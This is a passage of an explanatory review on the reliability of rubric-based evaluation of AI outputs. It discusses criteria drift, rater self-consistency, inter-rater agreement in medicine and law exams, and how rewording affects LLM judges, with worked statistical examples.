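People approve of criteria they would not have thought of. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, the dietitians and teachers wrote no criteria about visual formatting when they had only the prompt. After reading three outputs, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 such criteria and the teachers 1.8. This is an example of criteria drift, in which grading outputs changes a person's criteria. If they had been shown a finished rubric with a formatting criterion before they read any outputs, many of them would probably have approved that criterion.

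A reviewer who checks a rubric line by line can also miss criteria that are absent. The tenant might agree that a summary should state the deposit and the notice period, as the property manager's criteria require, without noticing that none of the criteria limits its length. People who agree on the criteria may still weight them differently, which was enough to change the winner in the rental example.

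## Does one person keep the same criteria over time?

The same person may write different criteria for rental summaries, or apply the old ones differently, after reading fifty of them over a few days. The best-known evidence comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* by Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024). They built an evaluation tool called EvalGen, watched nine people use it, and coined the term *criteria drift* for such changes.

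### The EvalGen study

EvalGen is an extension of ChainForge, an open-source tool for testing prompts. A user brings a prompt and a batch of outputs, then starts by letting OpenAI's GPT-4 suggest yes/no criteria, typing in their own, or grading at least five outputs before choosing any. The user then edits the list and assigns each criterion to a short program, which suits a word limit, or to a judge, which suits tone.

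In EvalGen, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion while the user grades outputs with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. EvalGen then keeps the candidate that best matches those grades. A final screen shows how many of the disliked outputs the chosen checks catch and how many of the liked outputs they wrongly fail. Each grade covers the whole output, so a thumbs down does not show which criterion the output failed.

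All nine participants had built products or pipelines with language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated the outputs from 100 tweets. Its prompt was to extract up to three well-known entities from each tweet, describe each in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to arrive at a set of checks they liked, and thought aloud as they worked.

The nine participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading. Five of them wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants required extracted entities to be proper nouns. At first they failed any output that contained another kind of entity, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to pass an output if most of its entities were proper nouns. Another participant became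 unsure what the rule against hashtags should exclude after noticing that some outputs contained "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Several participants realised they had to go back and change earlier grades. One twice gave a bad grade to an output that did not seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Consistent grades can therefore hide a change of mind. The two participants who graded outputs before choosing criteria said it helped, but it did not stop the criteria from changing later. Participants' agreement that the finished checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low confidence mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria.

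### Do criteria become clearer, or do they follow the outputs?

These results may mean that grading makes criteria clearer. The two participants may have wanted "mostly proper nouns" from the start without having put it into words. If so, each round of grading should bring the rubric closer to what its author wants, until the rubric stops changing. A user could then grade fifty outputs, settle on a rubric and start measuring.

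Shankar and colleagues make the stronger claim that some criteria depend on the outputs a person has seen. Participants adapted their criteria to the model's behaviour, so more time would not necessarily have settled the criteria. The researchers compare this to courts, where standards keep developing as new cases arrive. On this view, someone who had first read a better model's outputs, containing only proper nouns, would have had no reason to relax the criterion from "all" to "most".

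Evaluations would be much harder to reproduce if users' criteria changed with the outputs they read, because the standard would change along with the model being measured. Suppose that 40 of a model's 100 outputs contain only proper nouns and another 40 contain mostly proper nouns. The model's pass rate is 40% if the criterion requires only proper nouns and 80% if it requires mostly proper nouns. If the user scores this model under the first criterion in spring and its successor under the second in autumn, the successor will appear to have doubled the pass rate even if its outputs are identical. Grading more outputs at the start would not prevent this, since every new model or edited prompt produces new outputs, which may change the criteria again. Two users who want the same thing could also end up with different rubrics because they read different samples.

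The proper-noun example fits both readings. The participants may have lowered their standard because the model was poor, or they may have realised that the strict rule was never what they meant. To find out which, researchers would have to randomly assign similar people to different batches of outputs and compare the criteria they end up with. Shankar and colleagues did not do this, so their stronger claim is plausible but not yet shown.

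Nine people are also too few to estimate how common drift is, and they volunteered in reply to a Twitter post about this problem. The task was not their own and nobody depended on the results, so they probably started with less settled criteria than a property manager who has handled leases for years. But the study may also have missed some drift because the sessions were short. Only three participants started a second round, and more than half said they would have liked to revise further.

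Nine participants are enough to show that a person's criteria can drift, even when experienced developers are doing a simple task. The study by Szymanski and colleagues provides independent evidence, since its dietitians and teachers added formatting criteria after reading three outputs.

### The same rubric three weeks later

EvalGen's users could change their criteria, but Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, kept the criteria fixed and tested whether the scores stayed the same. They had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas twice, a median of 23 days apart. Each time, a participant rated seven ideas on eight defined criteria, such as originality and clarity, and gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10. A language model had written six of the ideas. The seventh, a summary of a published paper close to the participant's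 field, was the same both times, and participants did not know that one idea would return.

The average score of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01), which may be due to chance. The evidence for scatter in individual scores is much stronger. The intraclass correlation, in its strict form, was 0.59. The researchers calculated that one person's score has to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise, so a change from 5 to 8 could still be noise.

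Clarity had the lowest self-agreement of the eight criteria, with a weighted kappa of 0.28, and social acceptability had the highest, at 0.63. The interval for clarity is wide, from 0.02 to 0.54, so the result is weak evidence that someone whose own criterion is "clear" would apply it inconsistently. Clarity also had only three levels, and if most of the published ideas scored near the top, kappa would be low, as in any batch with lopsided scores.

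The researchers also estimated how much weight each criterion carried in the overall scores. They found no significant change between the two occasions, although the smallest adjusted p-value was 0.071, so they could have missed a modest shift. At face value, participants valued the same things both times but used the scale inconsistently.

After the first round, the researchers used the faculty members' ratings to tune an automatic evaluator, which then picked six ideas for each participant from the same pool of 100. On average, nearly three of the six had already appeared in the first round. The AI-generated ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, a gain that many studies would report as progress but that was smaller than the unchanged idea's gain of 0.44 points. Subtracting each participant's change on the unchanged idea from their change on the AI-generated ones gives an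 average of −0.16, calculated from unrounded figures.

The data do not establish whether the tuning worked, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain disappeared. Their correction relies on a single repeated idea per person, and single scores are noisy. The corrected figure has an interval from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the original 0.29.

A separate group of 24 researchers rated all seven of their ideas twice, and their average score rose by only 0.13, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that familiarity with the survey does not raise scores, but it is equally a reason to doubt that raters generally became more lenient. The design is still worth copying, because repeating an idea showed that an unchanged idea's score can rise by more than 0.29 points.

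### Repeating a choice after three days

A retest after three days leaves less time for a real change of mind than one after three weeks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one that drew on stored information about them and one that did not. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of the 75 (68.0%).

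When participants had called one answer "much better", they favored that answer again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%). When they had called it "slightly better", they did so in 17 of 29 (58.6%). This gap of 15 percentage points is weak evidence that strong preferences last longer, plausible as that is, because its standard error is about 11 points before accounting for all the comparisons coming from only ten people. Participants could also answer "about the same", so random answers would have matched only about 40% of the time, and even the slight preferences probably reflected more than chance.

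It is tempting to treat 68% as the most that any judge could achieve in predicting these people's choices, but a good judge could do better. Suppose that a person has a stable preference for every pair and expresses it with probability $p$ on each occasion, and ignore ties. The two choices match when the person expresses the preference both times or misses it both times, which happens with probability

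$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This equals 0.68 when $p$ is 0.8. A judge that always identified the stable preference would therefore match 80% of the choices made in a single session. The calculation assumes that the person has a stable preference.

### Unstable preferences and careless rating

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that a person often has no stable criteria. They searched PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot replies that people rated on a 100-point scale, and found 44 cases where one annotator had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once and given scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap in these cases was 35 points.

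One annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply to a question asking whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply can seem balanced or evasive, and the score depends on which comes to mind. The researchers classified 14 of the 44 cases, including this one, as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot.

Another annotator gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's question. The researchers attribute this and three similar cases to careless reading or confusion about the task. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, the survey researchers' term for answers from people who have no opinion. For example, one annotator rated a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They considered the one remaining case a genuine opinion that had not yet settled.

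The distinction matters to a rubric author because the remedies differ. If a rater sometimes judges a neutral answer to a controversial question "balanced" and sometimes "evasive", the criterion should state whether such an answer is good. A clearer definition will not help a rater who has not read the output. If nobody has a view on how good a greeting is, it may be best not to score greetings.

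The counts make the classification look more certain than it is. The researchers sorted the cases by reading the prompts and replies, without questioning the annotators, and an annotator who was clicking through quickly could easily have given the three scores for "Hello". They answer that inconsistencies also occur among annotators who pass attention checks, but a person can pass a check and still skim a reply. They matched the prompt, the reply and the model, but apparently not the earlier conversation, and a polite closing line might deserve 100 after good advice and 50 after bad advice.

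The 44 cases can't be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for their large gaps. In a wider search, 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. The replies were not identical in 71 of those pairs, so some of the differences in score may have been justified.

Discarding inconsistent raters can change the standard. Ghafouri and colleagues also analysed PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful various prompts are. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, and filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may be mechanical, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

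### Tools that make criteria easier to revise

If people discover their criteria by reading outputs, an evaluation tool should make those criteria easy to change. EvalGen's users had to finish one round and start another before they could add a criterion. Two systems from 2026 make revision easier.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, a system that can start without a rubric. A model compares pairs of texts and gives reasons for each verdict. The system merges the reasons into a list of criteria and assigns scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. It also displays rules that describe each score level, such as which symptoms put a patient in the most urgent group.

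An Attune user can add or delete criteria, edit a rule, drag a text to a different score, or describe a change in a chat window. Attune then rescores the whole batch with all the user's changes so far and shows which scores changed. For example, if a user drags one patient with breathing difficulties to a higher level, similar patients may move up too.

Eight experts in medicine, law, education and AI evaluation each used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes. Five added one or two criteria and five deleted one to three. They rarely went back to the list after this first inspection, but this does not rule out criteria drift, because they continued to change the rules and scores, and a standard can change there too. One participant, for example, told the chat assistant to give less weight to the number of examples in an essay and more to its persuasiveness, which did not change the list of criteria.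 Participants may also have accepted criteria that they would not have written themselves.

Participants rated both the quality of the scores and their sense of control at 4.0 out of 5 on average, but they had no other tool to compare Attune with. In a separate test on essays scored by experts, Chopra and colleagues simulated the user's feedback. Given one example for each score level, Attune matched the experts' exact score on 43% of essays, compared with 31% for an automatically optimised judge prompt. Attune evidently makes better use of feedback, but the researchers did not test whether a person would give the same feedback a week later.

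*EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that evaluates smaller pieces of text. The user writes the criteria, and a judge picks out the fragments of each output relevant to them, labels what each fragment does, and rates it as positive or negative. In an explanation of the immune system for a young child, the judge may rate a line about cells "shooting their special microscopic guns" as positive for engagement and negative for age-appropriateness. A user who disagrees with a rating can save the fragment as a positive example, a negative example, or something to ignore. These examples are added to the judge's prompt for the next run, and a map of all the fragments lets the user check whether similar ones now get the intended rating.

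Ten practitioners used both Evalet and a version that gave only an overall score and a justification for each criterion. With Evalet, they found 48% more cases in which the evaluation was inconsistent or differed from their own judgement, although Evalet also showed them many more individual ratings to disagree with. Participants said that it brought up aspects of the outputs they had not considered, so a tool that helps people find their criteria may also change them. Kim and colleagues did not measure whether participants' criteria became more stable.

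### Freezing the rubric or revising it

A user who freezes the rubric early can compare this month's scores with last month's, but the rubric contains only what the user thought of before reading many outputs. Revising it may bring the scores closer to what the user wants, but the new scores can't be compared with the old ones.

Suppose the tenant scores 500 summaries from one prompt, adds the criterion "mentions the notice period", and then scores 500 summaries from another prompt. If the second average is lower, the new criterion may be the only reason. To compare the prompts, the tenant has to rerun the judge on the first 500 summaries with the new rubric. This requires the old outputs, access to the same judge, and a record of which rubric version produced which scores.

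Human grades also go out of date, and replacing them takes more work. The expected answers a user enters to test a judge reflect how the user understood the criterion at the time. If the user later relaxes "all" to "most", they have to grade those examples again. Otherwise, a judge that follows the new criterion perfectly will appear to make mistakes.

Most users would probably do best to revise their criteria freely at first, on a batch that mixes outputs from every prompt or model they intend to compare, and then keep the rubric fixed until the comparison is finished. If people adapt their criteria to the outputs they have seen, a rubric developed on only one prompt's summaries may favor that prompt. If a user finds a serious omission halfway through, fixing it and rescoring a thousand summaries is usually better than putting the wrong prompt into production.

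## Do people agree when they apply the same criterion?

Two people who share a rubric can still give the same output different scores. Whether they agree seems to depend more on how much a criterion leaves to the rater's judgement than on whether it concerns style or fact. The evidence supports part of the common view that raters disagree mainly about style, which would let a user trust scores on factual criteria and treat scores on style as opinion. On that view, raters will agree on whether a summary of a rental contract states the right deposit, but not on whether it reads naturally.

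### Ratings of style

*When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analysed the scores that three undergraduates in Korean language and literature gave to 30 argumentative essays. School students wrote six and four language models wrote the other 24. The rubric had 16 criteria worth 100 points in total, with 40 for content, 10 for organisation and 50 for expression. These readers had helped write the rubric, so they presumably understood it better than most people understand someone else's. The table gives the strict form of the intraclass correlation for a single reader's score.

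| What the readers scored | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 0.62 | 0.43 to 0.78 |
| Total score | 0.61 | 0.41 to 0.77 |
| Expression | 0.49 | 0.28 to 0.69 |
| Content | 0.36 | 0.14 to 0.58 |
| Creative content | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.43 |
| Creative wording or style | 0.16 | −0.05 to 0.41 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 0.09 | −0.06 to 0.30 |

Agreement on creativity and natural phrasing was very weak, as the common view predicts. For natural phrasing, one reader scored the students below all four models on average, another scored them above all four, and the third scored them level with GPT-4o and above the other three.

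Agreement was lower on content (thesis, evidence and counterarguments) than on expression (vocabulary, grammar, spelling and register). If style were always harder to rate than substance, as is commonly believed, the order should have been the reverse. However, the intervals overlap too much to show that content is really harder to rate. Each part also includes a creativity criterion worth 10 points, which makes up a larger share of the 40 points for content than of the 50 for expression.

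The wording of the criteria offers a better explanation. Spelling belongs to expression, but scoring it takes little judgement, because an essay gets 10 points if errors stay below 1% of the word count, 5 if they are between 1% and 3%, and 0 if they are higher. All three readers gave all 24 model-written essays the full 10 points for spelling. For creative content, the rubric offers 10 points for "yes" and 0 for "no" but doesn't define "creative", so two readers who both find an argument mildly original can score it 10 points apart. For 47 of their 1,440 scores, readers ignored the rubric's options and chose a value in between.

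Most of this doesn't show in the total score. All three readers gave the students a lower average total than they gave any of the models. The average gap was 18.35 points, and spelling and register accounted for 44.7% of it. A large gap between two groups of essays raises the intraclass correlation, so the 0.61 for the total mostly shows that readers could tell messy essays from tidy ones.

Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text can also affect how they judge its style. The Korean readers recorded a guess about whether a student or a model had written each essay, so some of their disagreement about natural phrasing may have come from different guesses about authorship. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given literary style. Participants chose the AI-written passage 47.8% of the time when it was labelled correctly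 and 61.5% of the time when it was labelled as human-written.

The same study reports human agreement, but for a different task. AI judges also chose between passages and explained their choices, and two researchers marked which of six kinds of argument appeared in each of 196 explanations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.71 for arguments about formal constraints (such as the metre of a sonnet) and about wording, 0.70 for clarity, 0.49 for fit with the genre, 0.34 for voice and 0.27 for novelty.

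These figures measure how well two coders recognise an argument about voice, not whether they agree that a voice sounds natural. The 0.70 for clarity is therefore no evidence that raters agree on which text is clear. When both coders noticed the same argument, they almost always agreed on whether it was praise or criticism.

Haverals and Martin point out that the kappa paradox accounts for part of the low figures, because arguments about voice and novelty were rare. But the coders also found voice harder to identify than formal constraints, even in someone else's reasoning. Their figures imply that at least one coder saw an argument about voice in about 83 explanations, but both saw it in only 26. For formal constraints, the numbers were about 92 and 65.

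Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, compared how well raters agreed on tasks that were more or less open-ended. Their main experiment was about how users' expectations of a model affect their opinion of it, but three members of their lab also rated what the users produced, scoring 54 submissions for each task on four criteria. The average rank correlation between two raters was 0.39 for matching a target picture, 0.28 for a job application message, and 0.23 for inventing funny acronyms.

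Agreement fell as the tasks became more open-ended, but this is weak evidence of a trend because a single correlation from 54 submissions has a standard error of about 0.14. Agreement of 0.39 is surprisingly low, given that the raters had the target picture next to each submission. The same image generator drew every picture, so the submissions may have been too similar to rank consistently.

### Physicians and medical answers

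Raters can disagree even on factual subjects such as medicine. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, includes cases in which physicians marked whether a model's answer met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes/no marks from 186 physicians. The marks covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. Two physicians marked nearly every case, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

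Much of the 77.5% agreement would be expected by chance, because 77% of all the marks were "met". Two marks drawn at random from the pool would differ $2 \times 0.77 \times 0.23 = 35.4\%$ of the time, compared with the observed disagreement of 22.5%, so Krippendorff's alpha is roughly $1 - 0.225/0.354 = 0.36$.

Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in the marks into three components. Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for 2.4%, and differences in how easy the criteria were to meet accounted for 15.8%. The individual case accounted for the remaining 81.8%.

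The 81.8% is a share of the variation in the marks, not the share of disagreement that depends on the case. Some of that variation is what an evaluation should detect, because good answers should get "met" and bad ones "not met". Borgohain and Mariathas interpret all of the 81.8% as noise in the physicians' judgement, which is too pessimistic.

A rough calculation separates disagreement about the same case from real differences between the answers. When two people give yes/no marks to the same case, the variance between their marks averages half their disagreement rate, here $0.225/2 \approx 0.11$. The total variance of the marks is $0.77 \times 0.23 \approx 0.18$. Disagreement about the same case therefore accounts for a little over 60% of the total variance, including the 2.4% due to leniency. That leaves about 20 of the 81.8 percentage points for real differences between the answers.

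In a separate analysis, the choice of criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation in whether two physicians disagreed on a case, depending on the measure and the statistical model. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone will not raise agreement much.

The small percentage understates how much the criteria differed. Whether two particular physicians disagree on one case is largely a matter of luck, so even big differences between criteria explain little of the variation. For the simplest measure, the share was 3.9%. This corresponds to a standard deviation between criteria of

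$$\sqrt{0.039 \times 0.225 \times 0.775} \approx 0.08$$

or 8 percentage points. A criterion one standard deviation below the average would divide physicians on about 14% of cases, and one the same distance above it on about 31%, more than twice as often. All 34 criteria also came from HealthBench's set of consensus criteria. The comparison says little about how much someone could gain by replacing a single word such as "clear" with a proper definition.

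Missing information had a clearer effect. In a subset of 8,526 cases, another group of physicians had labelled the type of uncertainty in each conversation. The raters disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous. They disagreed on 13.4% where medical knowledge itself was uncertain, about the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. Physicians can apparently agree on how an answer should deal with an open medical question, but if a patient leaves out their age or symptoms, each physician may assume different details.

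A criterion on a medical subject can still be normative, meaning that it calls for a value judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the components of the criteria, and by majority vote 70% were normative. Disagreement was somewhat higher for criteria with a larger share of normative components. This is consistent with the Korean results, but the effect was small, and the three models agreed only moderately on what counted as normative (kappa 0.43). In the rental example, "states the deposit correctly" and "warns the tenant adequately about the deposit" both concern the facts of the contract, but raters will disagree more often about the second because they have to decide what is adequate.

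### One rule, two readings

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows where a grading rule in the Thai bar examination left room for judgement. Three trained examiners used the official grading regulation and a model answer to grade the same 15 essay answers from 0 to 10, five answers to each of three questions. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.36 overall. It was 0.75 for two of the questions together, but −0.34, worse than chance, for the other question, which was on company law.

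The regulation bases the score on whether the final answer is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct answer gets 0 to 1 point if the reasoning is unusable and 7 to 8 if it is good. Three candidates reached the correct conclusion on the company-law question without citing the section of the code that decides the matter. The regulation does not specify how many points to deduct for this omission.

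| Answer without the decisive section | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Candidate 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Candidate 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 |

All three examiners accepted that the conclusion was correct. Examiner A thought the omission ruined the argument, while B and C thought it was a flaw in a good one. A gave the highest score of the three on two other answers, so harsh grading alone doesn't explain the difference. Without the three disputed answers, alpha rises to 0.73. The sample is tiny, and the 95% interval for the overall alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71, but the individual scores show the cause of the disagreement better than a larger study's averages would.

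The average score for the first candidate is 5.3, which none of the examiners thought the answer deserved. Training the examiners to be more careful would not help either, because none of them had been careless. Adding a sentence to the regulation that states the penalty for leaving out a decisive section would probably remove most of the disagreement. Whoever writes that sentence has to decide what the examination should reward, which cannot be determined from agreement statistics.

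### When several ratings are defensible

Researchers usually validate a judge by collecting several human ratings of each output, combining them into one "gold label", often by majority vote, and counting how often the judge matches it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, object that many outputs have no single correct rating. They call a rating task indeterminate if more than one rating can be correct, because the output or the criterion is ambiguous or because raters disagree on principle.

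They trace variation in human ratings to real differences in interpretation, to lapses of attention, and to the rating form itself. The form matters when a rater considers several options reasonable but has to pick one. Suppose ten people answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a rental summary is clear. Three think that only "Yes" is reasonable, three think that only "No" is, and four could defend either. If $f$ is the share of those four who pick "Yes", the overall share of "Yes" answers is

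$$0.3 + 0.4f$$

If ten people must answer "Yes" or "No" about a summary, three may favour "Yes", three may favour "No", and four may find it borderline. If three of those four pick "Yes", the vote is 6 to 4 in favour and the gold label is "Yes". If only one does, the vote is 4 to 6 and the gold label is "No", even though nobody's opinion of the summary has changed. A forced choice also hides how strongly people disagree. A vote of 5 to 5 could mean that two groups firmly disagree, or that all ten people consider the summary borderline.

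Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters select every option they consider reasonable. For a yes/no criterion, a "Maybe" option is equivalent if the instructions tell raters to use it whenever both answers are defensible. Users who test a judge in EvalAssist by entering one expected answer per output also have to choose when more than one answer is reasonable. They could leave these borderline outputs out of the test or mark them separately.

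A forced choice can also make the wrong judge look best. Suppose one judge agrees with people on every clear-cut output but chooses "No" on borderline ones where people tend to choose "Yes", while another makes mistakes on clear-cut outputs but resolves borderline ones as people do. With enough borderline outputs, the second judge will match more gold labels.

Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of online comments. The usual validation method picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method picked. This was the largest gap they reported, it comes from a single dataset, and their own framework defines what counts as good performance. The result shows that the choice of validation method can change which judge a user gets, but it doesn't show how much performance a typical user loses.

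### Personal rankings of chatbots

People have even more freedom to disagree when they have no rubric. On Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site combines everyone's votes into one ranking. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) used data from 2023 to compute a separate ranking for each of 115 users who had voted at least 25 times, then correlated each personal ranking with the overall one.

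Gârbacea and colleagues computed each user's ranking in two ways. The Bradley-Terry model finds the set of strengths that best explains all of a user's votes at once. Elo, a rating system from chess, starts all the language models at the same rating and adjusts the ratings of the two being compared after each vote. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04 by Bradley-Terry and 0.43 by Elo. They conclude that many users have preferences fundamentally different from the crowd's, and that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most of them.

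Each user's votes were the same under both methods, so taste alone cannot explain why one figure is ten times the other. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry captures individual preferences that Elo averages away. A more likely explanation is that the methods handle small numbers of votes differently. Users asked 59 different questions on average, and the data covered 20 models. If each question produced one vote, each model would appear in about six of an average user's votes, or in two or three of the votes from someone who cast 25.

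A model that happens to win all of its two or three comparisons has no finite Bradley-Terry strength, because a higher value always fits the votes better. Software has to cap the value, but the model will still rank near the top. Under Elo, as Gârbacea and colleagues set it up, one vote can change a model's rating by at most 32 points, so a lucky win distorts the ranking less.

Few votes could also explain much of the remaining gap between 0.43 and perfect agreement. Suppose that all 115 users have identical tastes, and that the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Six votes measure a model's win rate with a standard error of about 20 points. The expected correlation between one user's win rates and the true ones is then about

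$$\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.20^2}} = 0.60$$

For a user with 25 votes, the standard error is about 32 points and the correlation falls to 0.43. People with exactly the same taste could therefore produce correlations close to those that Gârbacea and colleagues found. Their 95% interval for the Elo average, 0.39 to 0.48, does not rule this out, because it reflects how much users differ from one another and cannot correct for every user having few votes. The calculation does not establish how much of the gap is noise, because the 15 points are an assumption and simple win rates are not the same as Elo ratings.

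The users also asked about different things. Someone who wants help with code and someone who wants poems may rank the models differently even if they would agree on the quality of every answer. That would be a good reason for personal rankings, but it would not show that people have different standards.

### How to separate taste from noise

If disagreement reflects taste, each user should agree with themselves more than with other users. To test this in Chatbot Arena, researchers could randomly split each user's votes into two halves, compute a model ranking from each half, and check whether a user's two rankings correlate more with each other than with other users' rankings. All the halves would need to contain the same number of votes and cover similar questions. Otherwise, a user who only asks about code would look self-consistent just because both halves cover the same topic.

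With a rubric, raters can score the same outputs again later without seeing their earlier scores. Leave aside differences in strictness, and divide the variance of the scores into a part that all raters share ($\sigma^2_{\text{shared}}$), a part that is particular to one rater but returns on the second occasion ($\sigma^2_{\text{personal}}$), and noise ($\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$). If $\sigma^2_{\text{total}}$ is their sum, the expected correlations are

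$$r_{\text{others}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{shared}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{total}}} \qquad r_{\text{self}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{shared}} + \sigma^2_{\text{personal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{total}}}$$

Suppose several property managers score the same 50 summaries twice, and their scores correlate at 0.70 with their own earlier scores and at 0.45 with each other's. Then 45% of the variation is shared, 30% is noise, and the remaining 25%, the difference between the two correlations, comes from stable personal readings of the criterion. A more precise definition of the criterion could reduce the personal share, and averaging repeated ratings would reduce the noise.

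Most of the existing studies lack a second set of scores from the same rater. No physician in the HealthBench data marked the same case twice, and the Korean readers scored each essay once. The Thai examiner who gave 1, 1 and 2 to three answers with the same omission evidently read the criterion consistently, but only within one round of grading.

Pathology offers a rough comparison. Borgohain and Mariathas cite one study in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding in breast biopsies, only 53% of the time, and another in which agreement on such cases was 48%. If the figures are comparable, pathologists agree with themselves barely more often than with others, so most of the disagreement is noise. But the studies may have defined agreement differently, so the five-point gap is weak evidence.

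A rater can pass this test and still have misread the rubric, because someone who misunderstands it may misapply it the same way every time. Their scores will then look like a stable personal taste. The simplest check is to tell the rater what the rubric's author meant and ask for a new score. If the property manager who wrote the rubric explains that "clear" means leaving no doubt about what each side owes, a rater who had been rewarding short sentences may change the score. A rater who understands the explanation and still finds the summary unclear genuinely disagrees with the manager.

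## Does rewording the judge's instructions change the score?

A user can explain to a human rater what "clear" means, but a judge model has only the judge prompt. Suppose one user types "Is this summary clear? Answer Yes or No", and a colleague who wants the same thing types "Say whether the summary below is clear, Yes or No". If the two prompts produce different scores for the same summary, the difference is measurement error.

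A judge can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same scores after the meaning of the criterion has changed.

### Separating wording from noise

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) ran the largest test of rewording. They gave 25 judges 880 items from existing datasets with human labels, pairing each item with two instructions meant to differ only in wording. For example, one instruction begins "Rate the coherence of this text from 1 (incoherent) to 5 (very coherent)", and another begins "How coherent is the following text?" and gives the same scale.

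Their Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items on which a judge gives the same answer under both wordings:

$$\text{JSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta(a_i, b_i)$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the judge's answers to item $i$ under the two wordings, and $\delta$ is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Like other measures of consistency, the score does not measure accuracy.

Judges change some of their answers even when the prompt stays the same, so a low score does not prove that the wording caused the changes. Suppose a judge gives the same answer for 88% of rental summaries under two different wordings, and for 95% when it receives identical wording twice. Noise then accounts for 5 points of disagreement, and wording accounts for the other 7. Bellibatlu and colleagues use this second figure, the difference between the two agreement rates, as their main measure, and they collected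 repeat runs for every judge.

The subtraction is misleading when a judge is very noisy. In the extreme case, a judge that picks "Yes" or "No" at random with equal probability gives the same answer twice 50% of the time, whether or not the wording changes. The difference is zero, so the judge appears unaffected by rewording even though its answers are random.

The same thing happens in milder cases. For a single output, let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities that the judge gives answer $k$ under the two wordings. If repeat agreement is averaged over both wordings, the expected difference is

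$$\text{agreement across wordings} - \text{repeat agreement} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$$

On a borderline summary, a steady judge might answer "Yes" every time under one wording and "No" every time under the other. Its agreement with itself would fall from 100% on repeated runs with the same wording to 0% across wordings. For a noisy judge, the same change in wording might only lower the chance of "Yes" from 70% to 30%. Its agreement would then fall by just 16 points, from 58% to 42%.

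The measured effect of wording can shrink even as scores become much less reproducible. This happened when Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on the coherence task in two ways. When they called the model directly, its agreement was 99.8% on repeats and 79.2% across wordings, a loss of 20.6 percentage points. When they ran it inside an agent program that sent it fifty items at a time, agreement fell to 68.4% on repeats and 56.0% across wordings, a loss of 12.4 points.

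Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore leave out any result where repeat agreement is below 90%, which removed 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task. Including the noisy judges would reduce the average loss on coherence from 18.1 points to 15.8.

### Results by task and judge

| Task | What the judge does | Judges counted | Average loss from rewording | Reliably above 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
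| Coherence | Scores a summary from 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 points | Yes |
| Factuality | Answers yes or no about a statement | 24 | 5.7 points | Yes |
| Preference | Picks the better of two responses | 20 | 4.5 points | No |
| Relevance | Picks the more relevant of two passages | 24 | 3.4 points | No |

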